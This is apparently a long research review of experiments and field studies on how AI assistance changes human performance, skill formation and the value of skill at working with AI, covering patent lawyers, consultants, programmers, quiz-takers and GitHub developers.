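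METR's 19% slowdown doesn't show how AI would affect a programmer's speed in late 2026. The tasks in that trial took about two hours on average, and the best models at that point could complete one-hour tasks only about half the time. Developers had to check and repair many failed attempts. Current models can do much longer tasks on their own, but working on an old project with a million lines of code and strict standards is still harder than completing a self-contained test.

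The evidence on who gains is also dated. Copilot's early versions could only assist. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI that only assists favours less knowledgeable people, while one that works alone favours experts who still know more than it does. Junior staff gained more in Cui and colleagues' trials, as the model predicts for AI that only assists, but that is no reason to expect the same from agents. Four robot engineers are too few to test the model's prediction about AI that works alone.

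METR's newer tests suggest where experts may still have an advantage. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth building calls for similar judgement, but most of the trials did not test it. Researchers gave the apprentices and freelancers their tasks, and METR's developers chose theirs before they knew whether they could use AI.

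## What people can do after the AI is taken away

The trials in the last three sections mostly scored work that people did with AI. A lawyer or programmer can hand in better work because the tool did more of it, so these scores cannot show whether the person learned anything. That matters if getting good results from AI takes judgement, because people have to acquire that judgement somewhere. A few trials have tested people after taking the AI away.

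### Better patents, uneven learning

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms. Autor is the MIT economist behind the *Expertise* model, and his six co-authors work for Google. Patent drafting suits this kind of study because small wording choices matter. A patent's claims define what it protects, and stray words like "must" or "essential", which patent lawyers call "patent profanity", can narrow those claims needlessly.

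*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, gives the most detailed account of the trial's design outside the paper. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the 133 patent lawyers InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, add text, comment on drafts and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept using their usual legal software. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026. During that time, Google updated InFlow several times and moved its chat function to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

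The lawyers twice drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings. At the end, they all worked without AI to correct a patent application full of errors. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece for qualities such as accuracy and enforceability, without knowing who had used InFlow.

| Task | Who could use AI | Finished, without and with InFlow | Effect of having InFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
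| Draft after 10 days | InFlow group | 35 and 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft after 90 days | InFlow group | 31 and 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Review after 90 days | Nobody | 29 and 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors on the drafts. On the review task, seniors who had used InFlow for three months did better than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but they had more strong results and more weak ones.

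In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He meant that AI brings juniors' work closer to seniors' while they have it, but leaves juniors further behind once it is gone. His explanation is that only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could use the tool to improve their own skills. The juniors fell behind because the seniors improved, not because the juniors got worse on average.

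The trial is too small to establish that seniors and juniors gained by different amounts. Only 24 juniors finished the review task, and seven of them were in the group without InFlow. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a standard error of about 0.26 SD for the seniors' gain and 0.45 SD for the juniors'. The true effect on juniors could therefore be anything from a large loss to a large gain, and the difference between the two groups' gains is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 SD. Adjusting for differences between lawyers can reduce these errors, but probably not by enough to establish the difference. The wider spread of juniors' scores is just as uncertain, because one or two unusual people can change the spread of a group of seven. The improvement in drafts is more trustworthy, since two different tasks gave almost the same result.

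About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the review task. The share was similar with and without InFlow (31% and 33%), but different kinds of people may still have left each group. The trial's preregistration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants and planned review tasks in both rounds. But the lawyers reviewed a patent without AI only at the end, so the researchers could not measure how much any one lawyer had improved.

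The review task may also have favoured InFlow's users, because the researchers had AI generate the faulty application. Lawyers who had spent three months reading AI's drafts may have learned to spot the mistakes AI tends to make. That ability would be useful, but it would be closer to skill with AI than to a general improvement in reviewing patents.

Google ran the trial, paid for it and supplied the tool, and the participating firms draft patents for Google. Blind grading protects the scores from most favouritism, but Google still helped decide what to test. Three months is also a short time in a profession where, by the trial's definition, becoming senior takes seven years.

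### Learning something new

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group on work outside their training, whereas the patent lawyers had used AI for work they already did. Most of the consultants had no experience of coding. Each attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 could explain well but could not complete by itself. A randomly chosen group had GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and other public resources.

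Consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 on a prediction problem. Those who already knew some coding matched professional data scientists working without AI on the first two tasks. On the prediction problem, the consultants with GPT-4 scored well below the professionals.

Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it earlier did better. They compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. But the control group, which had spent the same hours struggling with the tasks, did not do better either. The result shows that people can do much better work with AI without learning more. Few people could learn data science in an afternoon, so this is not evidence that AI stopped anyone from learning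 it.

Attrition is a problem here too. Wiles and colleagues give the size of the experiment as 573 people, but they also describe a trial of 986 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work.

The ChatGPT users were also overconfident in it afterwards. They were worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve, despite having just had training and up to three hours of practice. As in the earlier trial at the same firm, a short course in using AI does not seem to have taught people when to rely on it.

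*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that AI reduced learning. The study gave 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. Half the programmers had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

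In Shen and Tamkin's research at Anthropic, programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who hadn't averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers most need when they check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

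These were experienced programmers, so general expertise did not protect them. If Autor is right that people need a mental model before they can learn from AI, it may have to be a model of the particular thing they are learning. The instructions may also have contributed. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and people in less of a hurry might have read the AI's code more carefully. The German apprentices in the previous section showed no such loss, perhaps because their control group had no internet access and so had less chance to learn.

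### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

What people learned varied widely with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every participant's screen and found six patterns of AI use. In three, people kept thinking about the code, for example by asking for explanations or asking only conceptual questions. Average quiz scores for these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%, about as good as the average without AI or better. For the other three, which included handing over the whole job, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Handing over the whole job was the fastest approach. However, the six patterns covered only 26 people, so each average is based on about four.

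*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in much larger groups, though with simpler tasks. The researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people practised on 12 fraction problems and then took a test of three more. During practice, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning. On the test, this group solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while people who had practised without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

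That comparison was unfair. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone with three easy problems before anyone had access to AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% for the AI group and 77% for the control group), and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The third experiment tested the reading comprehension of 201 people. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the test questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

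At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of AI during practice | Share of AI group | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (control group) | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, so the whole average loss came from those who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and that choice clearly affects the comparisons in this table. People who ignored the AI had practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. By the same reasoning, some of those who asked for answers would have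 made little effort anyway. The groups had done equally well on the three easy problems, but those were too easy to reveal much about motivation.

The randomised comparison shows that a quarter of an hour with AI can make people do worse straight afterwards, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish whether the effect lasts. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the tool. If the effect did last, it would matter most to people learning a profession, who have to spend years on problems they cannot solve at first.

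Experts seem more likely to use AI in ways that go with learning. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often split up a task, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its answers or let it do the job. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to complete less of the task, so a junior with a deadline has good reason to choose methods that teach her less. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI users did better on a later task without AI only if they had also worked hard themselves.

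### Where future experts would come from

These results support the argument that AI favours today's experts because they learned their trade without it. In law, for example, Cline (2026) argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that lawyers become competent through years of supervised practice, including the drafting and research that AI increasingly does for them. Doctoral students in mathematics face a similar problem if AI can prove the small results they used to practise on.

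*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains why sensible people might fail to become experts. When AI is usually right, following its advice is the rational choice every time, but doing so removes the practice they need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a junior makes the right decision 70% of the time and AI 95%, and that working alone would raise her steadily to 97% over 1,000 decisions. She would make about 165 mistakes in that period, compared with the AI's 50. After that, she would make two fewer mistakes per hundred decisions than the AI, so she would need another 5,750 decisions to make up for the 115 extra mistakes. Her employer has little reason to wait if she may leave first, or if AI may reach 98% in the meantime.

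Some signs suggest that apprenticeships are changing. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a set of interviews with junior software developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about business rules and overall design, which may be a better use of a senior's time, but most thought they were learning less deeply. Junior hiring has weakened too. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

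The use of research assistants in economics has changed little so far. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used AI to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers. The share that thanked a research assistant, often someone preparing for a career in economics, fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. Papers come out long after the research begins, so the effect of the newest tools may not show yet.

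If fewer people learn a trade, those who already know it become scarcer, and in Autor and Thompson's model their pay rises. For some years, the best users of AI might then be people who trained before it arrived. Their advantage would be expertise in the trade rather than a separate talent for using AI, which fits the view that more skilled people gain more from AI.

Existing experts may not keep that advantage if they stop practising. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a study of doctors who began routinely using AI during colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The AI was not generative, and the study was observational, so a change in patients or working conditions may explain some of the fall.

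Better training might avoid much of the problem. In the example above, the junior could decide first and only then look at the AI's answer. She would still get practice, and her clients would not suffer from her mistakes, though the work would take her longer. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital that test the two uses of AI separately, giving medical novices AI during training, during diagnosis, in both or in neither. Shen and Tamkin's results for more engaged programmers also suggest that people can learn while using AI. But those programmers chose to work that way, and ordering a reluctant junior to ask for explanations may not have the same effect. Liu and colleagues doubt that changing users' habits will be enough while AI gives complete answers on request.

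Someone also has to fund the slower method. According to *The Capability Transfer*, IBM has said it will triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure a supply of future senior staff. The new jobs involve less coding and more work with customers, so IBM is changing what juniors learn as well as how many it hires.

A more radical reply is that future experts won't need the old skills. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer patents written by AI to those written by humans in blind tests. Both companies sell or build AI, but if the lawyers are right, a junior who never learns to draft patents may lose little. Liu and colleagues object that some skills are worth learning because other skills depend on them. Pupils who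 never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they always have a calculator.

The main question is whether people can learn to judge work without first learning to do it. Juniors in the patent trial spent three months using a tool that wrote and criticised drafts, and on average they became no better at reviewing drafts. This is weak evidence, because there were only 24 juniors and nobody tried to teach them to review. A firm could test this properly by training some new lawyers to draft and others to review AI drafts from their first day, then asking both groups to review the same faulty patent.

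## Measuring skill at working with AI

Some people in the earlier trials benefited more from AI than others did, but most participants did only one or two tasks with it, so luck could explain the difference. To learn whether skill with AI is distinct from skill at working alone, researchers have to score the same people on several tasks with AI and several without it. They can then check whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI.

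### Two scores for each person

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) made this comparison using data that Chang and colleagues had collected for a test called ChatBench. The 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. They typically answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. The chatbot, assigned at random, was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta.

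People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama got only 39% right by itself.

Counting correct answers would be unfair, because some people happened to get harder questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of all 396 questions and the skill of all the participants at the same time. In this model,

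chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(score − difficulty)</sup>)

A person whose score equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Everyone has one score for working alone and another for working with AI. Each question also has two difficulties, because AI makes some questions much easier and others hardly easier.

Suppose Nadia scores 1.0 alone and 1.2 with AI, while Tom scores 0 alone and 1.8 with AI. These are their chances on two questions:

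| | Score | Question of difficulty 0 | Question of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia alone | 1.0 | 73% | 50% |
| Tom alone | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| Nadia with AI | 1.2 | 77% | 55% |
| Tom with AI | 1.8 | 86% | 69% |

Nadia is ahead without AI but behind with it. The more often the order of two people reverses like this, the lower the correlation between scores with and without AI.

Riedl and Weidmann found a correlation of 0.34 between solo skill and scores with AI in the full sample. That is probably too low, because three questions are a poor measure of solo skill. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 0.79. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, so 0.64 leaves 59% unpredicted. Riedl and Weidmann use the top of the range for their more cautious claim that solo skill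 leaves at least 38% of the variation in scores with AI unpredicted.

The last column below shows what these correlations imply about the best performers if both scores follow bell curves. The figures are calculated rather than counted from actual participants.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Variation left unpredicted | Share of the top tenth on one score who are also in the top tenth on the other |
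|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and with AI, full sample | 0.34 | 88% | 24% |
| Alone and with AI, six solo questions | 0.64 | 59% | 42% |
| The same, top of the plausible range | 0.79 | 38% | 55% |
| Alone and alone again | 0.82 | 33% | 58% |

The last row comes from a check in which Riedl and Weidmann compared people's scores on two rounds of solo questions. Even after a correction for the small number of questions, the correlation was only 0.82. People may have tired or lost interest between rounds, and that could also have happened before the round with AI, which always came last. The figure of 0.64 should therefore be compared with 0.82 rather than 1, and the plausible ranges of the two figures overlap. The best estimates still point to a separate skill, but "at least 38%" overstates how decisive the evidence is.

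### A substitute for one skill and a complement to another

AI also brought people's scores closer together. Riedl and Weidmann report that the spread shrank by about 59% measured as variance, which is about 35% in standard deviations. They acknowledge that part of the reduction is a ceiling effect.

This levelling doesn't rule out a separate skill at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann split each person's score with AI into the part that solo skill predicts and the part that it doesn't. The second part is skill with AI in the strict sense. On a question that an average person working alone has a 50% chance of answering correctly, someone whose solo score is one point higher has a 73% chance. When both use AI, on a question where the average person has a 50% chance, the same solo advantage raises the chance only to about 61%. In this quiz, AI therefore substitutes for solo skill by supplying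 much of what the stronger person knew.

Someone 1 SD above average in skill with AI would have about a 66% chance on that question. If GPT-4o were 1 SD better than usual at that kind of question, the same person's lead would be equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 76%. The skill is worth more where the AI is stronger, so the two are complements. An AI's ability to answer a question doesn't help someone who asks it badly or rejects the right answer. In Riedl and Weidmann's simulations, people who would have been right alone ended up wrong with GPT-4o on 8.6% of questions, most of which GPT-4o could answer by itself.

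The evidence that AI substitutes for solo skill is stronger than the evidence that it complements skill with AI. Adding these interactions to the statistical model improved its predictions by only slightly more than the margin of error. The result also comes from comparing questions that were easy for an AI model with questions that were hard for it, so it doesn't show that skill with AI becomes more valuable each time a company releases a better model.

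### Working out what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann suspect that the skill consists partly of working out what information the AI already has and what the user needs to add. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the general ability to reason about what others know and intend, which predicts how well people work in human teams. Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 score each user's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability, such as a user explaining how much physics they already knew or asking the chatbot whether it could be wrong.

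People who scored higher on theory of mind did better with AI, but they were not clearly better alone. The estimated link with solo performance was 0.40, which could be due to chance. The link was 0.65 stronger with AI, but the plausible range, 0.02 to 1.26, almost includes zero. A stricter scoring that left out mere politeness gave a clearer difference. Even so, the correlation between theory of mind and skill with AI was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

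Another result suggests a more ordinary skill, giving the chatbot the whole question. GPT-4.1 also rated how helpful the chatbot's replies were, and ratings were much lower when users' messages departed further from the wording of the quiz question. Users who pasted in the full text gave the chatbot everything it needed. At work, there is often no written question to paste, and describing the problem may be most of the job. A test like this could therefore overstate the value of an easily learned trick and miss skills that matter in a profession.

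### Knowing how far to trust yourself

Users also have to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Suppose two clerks each catch 65% of forged signatures and an AI catches 80%. One clerk knows how often she is wrong, so she usually defers to the AI. The other thinks she catches 90%, so she usually overrules it. They are equally good alone, but the first will do much better with AI.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 Americans to look at photographs of 160 people and estimate how likely each person was to be over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimates for half of the photographs. The AI was a model that guesses ages from faces, not a chatbot, and only about 6% of people working alone were more accurate.

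*Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. About four fifths of the participants were overconfident.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Less accurate people gained more, but among people who were equally accurate alone, those whose calibration was 1 SD better gained an extra 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average gain. Overconfident people did worse when the AI was right, because they ignored it, while underconfident people did worse when it was wrong. Calibration made no clear difference to people who had no AI, so it fits the definition of skill with AI better than anything Riedl and Weidmann measured from users' messages.

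Teaching calibration could help the least accurate people most, because they also tended to be the worst calibrated in this experiment. AI narrowed the gap in accuracy between the 25th and 75th percentiles by 34%, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have narrowed the gap by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. They did not train anyone themselves, but they cite experiments in which less than an hour of training improved calibration.

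Caplin and colleagues measured only how well people knew their own limits. They told participants roughly how good the AI was, and the AI attached an accurate probability to each guess. A chatbot's explanation can be just as fluent when it is wrong, so users have to judge the AI's reliability as well as their own. Practice may not teach them this, since the consultants in Wiles and colleagues' trial were still overconfident in GPT-4 after using it.

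Trust can also be mistaken for skill. Riedl and Weidmann analysed earlier experiments in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI they could not talk to. People differed almost as much in how readily they followed the advice as in how good their judgement was. Someone who usually follows an AI's advice will look skilled when the AI is mostly right and unskilled when it is often wrong. The quiz may have partly measured this habit, particularly among people who used GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the average participant.

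### When a better model arrives

A skill that depends on one model's quirks may lose its value when the next model comes out. Jahani, Manning and colleagues studied such a change in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible in at least ten attempts, using one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. The best fifth won an $8 bonus.

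People using DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 SD. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the improvement, which must have come from the model alone. The other half came from people writing different prompts for the better model. These prompts were 24% longer on average, mostly because they described the picture in more detail. They brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which could not use the extra detail.

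How people use AI therefore matters, but this experiment is weak evidence that it distinguishes the best practitioners from others. Participants adapted to DALL-E 3 by trial and error within 25 minutes, without training or knowing that they had a newer model. Jahani and colleagues found no sign that strong performers gained more than weak ones from changing their prompts. If nearly everyone can adapt this quickly, adapting is unlikely to give anyone a lasting advantage.

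A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts, which removed 58% of the improvement. The rewriter was designed to make pictures more detailed, not to copy a picture it had no access to, so this result doesn't show that AI can't write good prompts. Eisenmann and colleagues later found that a 2024 version of GPT-4o matched professional artists at writing prompts for a similar copying task.

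Jahani and colleagues' theory also predicts that prompting skill will matter less as models improve. In their model, people keep refining a prompt until further effort isn't worth it, and the quality of the result is then

quality = 1 − *k* ÷ (*m* × *p*)

where *m* is the model's ability, *p* is the person's prompting skill, *k* is the cost of effort and 1 is a perfect result. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and two people have prompting skills of 0.25 and 0.5.

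| Model's ability | Result with prompting skill 0.25 | Result with prompting skill 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In theory, doubling the model's ability halves the gap, and in the experiment weaker performers did gain more from the upgrade to DALL-E 3. But the prediction depends on the task having a perfect result that nobody can surpass, such as an exact copy of a picture or the right answer to a quiz question. Writing a novel or choosing a research problem has no such limit, and a better model may let a skilled user attempt something more ambitious.

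Riedl and Weidmann expect the opposite, that stronger models will make skill with AI more valuable, especially for people who use them for many kinds of task. Neither study can settle this, because no participant in either one used more than one model. Someone who worked well with Llama might have been mediocre with GPT-4o. Researchers would need to follow the same people through several generations of AI to learn whether their skill lasts or is specific to one product. GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 also needed much more guidance than current agents, and none of these experiments tested whether people can give an agent a long assignment and notice when it has gone wrong.

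### AI interaction competence

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a separate skill, "AI interaction competence", which is the ability to get useful answers from AI, check them and apply them. Anand and Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except language models. Everyone then sat an exam and could bring a page of notes.

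The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%. Students with more AI interaction competence benefited more from ChatGPT. The benefit did not clearly depend on their university grades or their scores on an earlier exam. Anand and Idan conclude that this competence has become more important than traditional academic ability.

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Anand and Idan first say that students rated themselves on the competence in a survey, but later say that they inferred it from students' behaviour without asking for a self-rating. They also report that its effect was statistically significant but don't give its size, so it could have been large or trivial. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, which makes the remaining students harder to compare. The exam tested what students had learned from AI, not how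 well they could work with it.

In two other studies, it is also hard to separate skill with AI from background or chance. Among the German IT apprentices, those who rated their own AI literacy highly generally gained more from ChatGPT, but they may also have been better programmers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared people with different levels of AI literacy and of knowledge about energy use in buildings. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups, favouring those with more AI literacy, and chance alone would produce about one such difference.

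### Experience and training

If skill with AI exists, people should be able to acquire it. Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of this in a sample of conversations with its Claude models from one week in February 2026. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when the researchers also allowed for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

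Axios based its report of a divide between experienced users and newcomers on this evidence, which comes from real use of much newer models than those in the experiments. But Anthropic acknowledges that selection may explain the difference, partly because people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

A gap of this size could arise solely because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 90% of the first group but only 40% of the second are still using Claude after six months, the remaining users will succeed in about 74% of their conversations, even though nobody has improved. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and experienced users may make success easier for it to recognise, for example by stating clearly what they want.

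Following the same people over time would avoid some of these problems. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) identified habits in two collections of conversations between programmers and AI, and found that they didn't consistently improve. This is a reason to doubt that practice alone explains the success of Claude's long-standing users. People may still be able to learn these habits, since the programmers weren't getting any teaching or feedback.

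Training studies provide better evidence because they can assign people to training at random. The results so far mostly concern learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Hou and colleagues had 95 undergraduates study construction engineering. On a test without AI, those who had studied using AI and a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 SD higher than those who had only lecture slides. Those who had used AI without the guide scored 0.09 SD higher than the slides-only group. With about 30 students in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, though a difference as large as 0.86 SD is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had the guide while they studied, so the result shows that good instructions help but doesn't show whether students acquired a skill they could use later.

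In a compulsory programming course, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Anand and Idan gave some beginners a map of the topics to study with ChatGPT. Those students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores varied less. The map seemed to help students with little AI interaction competence most, though both results were only borderline significant. If a page of guidance can replace much of the skill, people who have the skill will not stay ahead for long. Anand and Idan recommend courses of 60 to 90 minutes in using AI, but they didn't test one.

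Trials of training for work with AI have been less encouraging. The consultants' short course in prompting did not stop them from accepting GPT-4's wrong answer in the brand case. Writing a clear request may be easier to teach than knowing when to reject the reply. Better evidence will come from *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), a trial in Swiss schools that runs until 2028. It will test whether a brief course in using AI improves pupils' applications for apprenticeships, their mock interviews and what they do after leaving school.

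## Records of real output in code, images and science

The tests in the previous section took minutes or hours. Records of published work cover years and include people at the top of their fields, who seldom join trials. But selection is a problem throughout, and many of the records lack information about who used AI, so researchers often have to infer it from the work itself, which can introduce errors.

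### Code from the years of chat assistants

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job). Most of their human examples came from 2018, before AI could write useful code. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write code from the description. Both sets therefore did much the same jobs, so the classifier had to learn differences in how the code was written. Given a random pair of new functions, one by AI and one by a human, it would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

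The researchers applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes to a program) that about 160,000 developers made between 2019 and 2024 on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' new Python functions. People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced users used it for 27%.

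To estimate AI's effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with their own past. Suppose Mia made 100 commits in a quarter when she used no AI, and 110 a year later when AI wrote 29% of her functions. If developers whose AI use hadn't changed went from 100 to 106 over the same year, the researchers would attribute Mia's extra rise of about 4% to AI. As in the customer-support study, comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences between them, such as talent. But if Mia also started an exciting new project that year, the researchers would wrongly credit AI with the extra work.

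On average, moving from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers accounted for all of the gain. Their output rose by 6.2%, and they also began combining software libraries in new ways. Early-career developers had no significant gain in output or in new library combinations. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes. If so, AI is amplifying the advantage of existing skill in real work, whereas in the Copilot trials it helped junior staff more.

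The contrast between the groups is uncertain. A significant gain in only one of them does not establish that they differ, because the other estimate may be less precise. The classifier's errors also pull the estimated effects towards zero, and may do so more for early-career developers if they wrote fewer functions to classify. The average gain was different in a preprint version, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which drew on a larger set of commits and reported 2.4% at almost the same level of AI use. Daniotti and colleagues calculate that experiments with programmers imply a gain of 6% to 16% at that level. Commits, like pull requests, are also a crude measure of output. The researchers did not measure the quality of the code, and they left the very best developers to later work.

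### Coding agents on GitHub

These data end before most developers had agents. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) collected more than 300,000 commits that carried an AI tool's label and found that the number of such commits rose sharply from mid-2025.

Agents could let programmers work in languages they never learned. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, tested this with 5,346 developers who adopted Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which labels the commits it helps to write. They compared developers who started between April and September 2025 with developers who had not yet started but later did. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About 1.2 of the added languages did not appear in the developer's earlier records. The effect then shrank but lasted for months.

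Quispe and Xu call this "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A Python programmer who directs an agent can release a program in another language, such as Rust, without being able to write it. They acknowledge the main weakness of their evidence, which is that a developer may install Claude Code because they have already decided to build something in Rust. The new project would then explain both the use of the agent and the new language.

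They left out every commit labeled as Claude's, and about two thirds of the rise in languages remained, so the rise was not just the agent's own work. But the same result would appear if a new project had caused the rise, because the developer's own commits to that project would also be in new languages. Quispe and Xu both have ties to GitHub, which sells a competing agent.

Developers who had used few languages before started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with wider experience. Quispe and Xu conclude that this depends on how much unfamiliar work a person has left to try, combined with the ability to specify and check it. Ide and Talamàs instead predict that AI that works alone favours the most knowledgeable people. Both can be right, because a specialist may be highly expert in her one language. Counting languages also doesn't show who produces the best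 software.

Experienced developers seem to use agents differently. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 9,427 pull requests that agents had helped to produce by August 2025. They compared 390 core developers, who did the most work on their projects, with 1,311 peripheral ones. The core developers mostly gave agents documentation and tests to write. The peripheral ones also gave them bug fixes and new features in roughly equal measure, and more often accepted the result without running the project's automatic checks. Both groups together left about 74% of the agents' pull requests unmodified.

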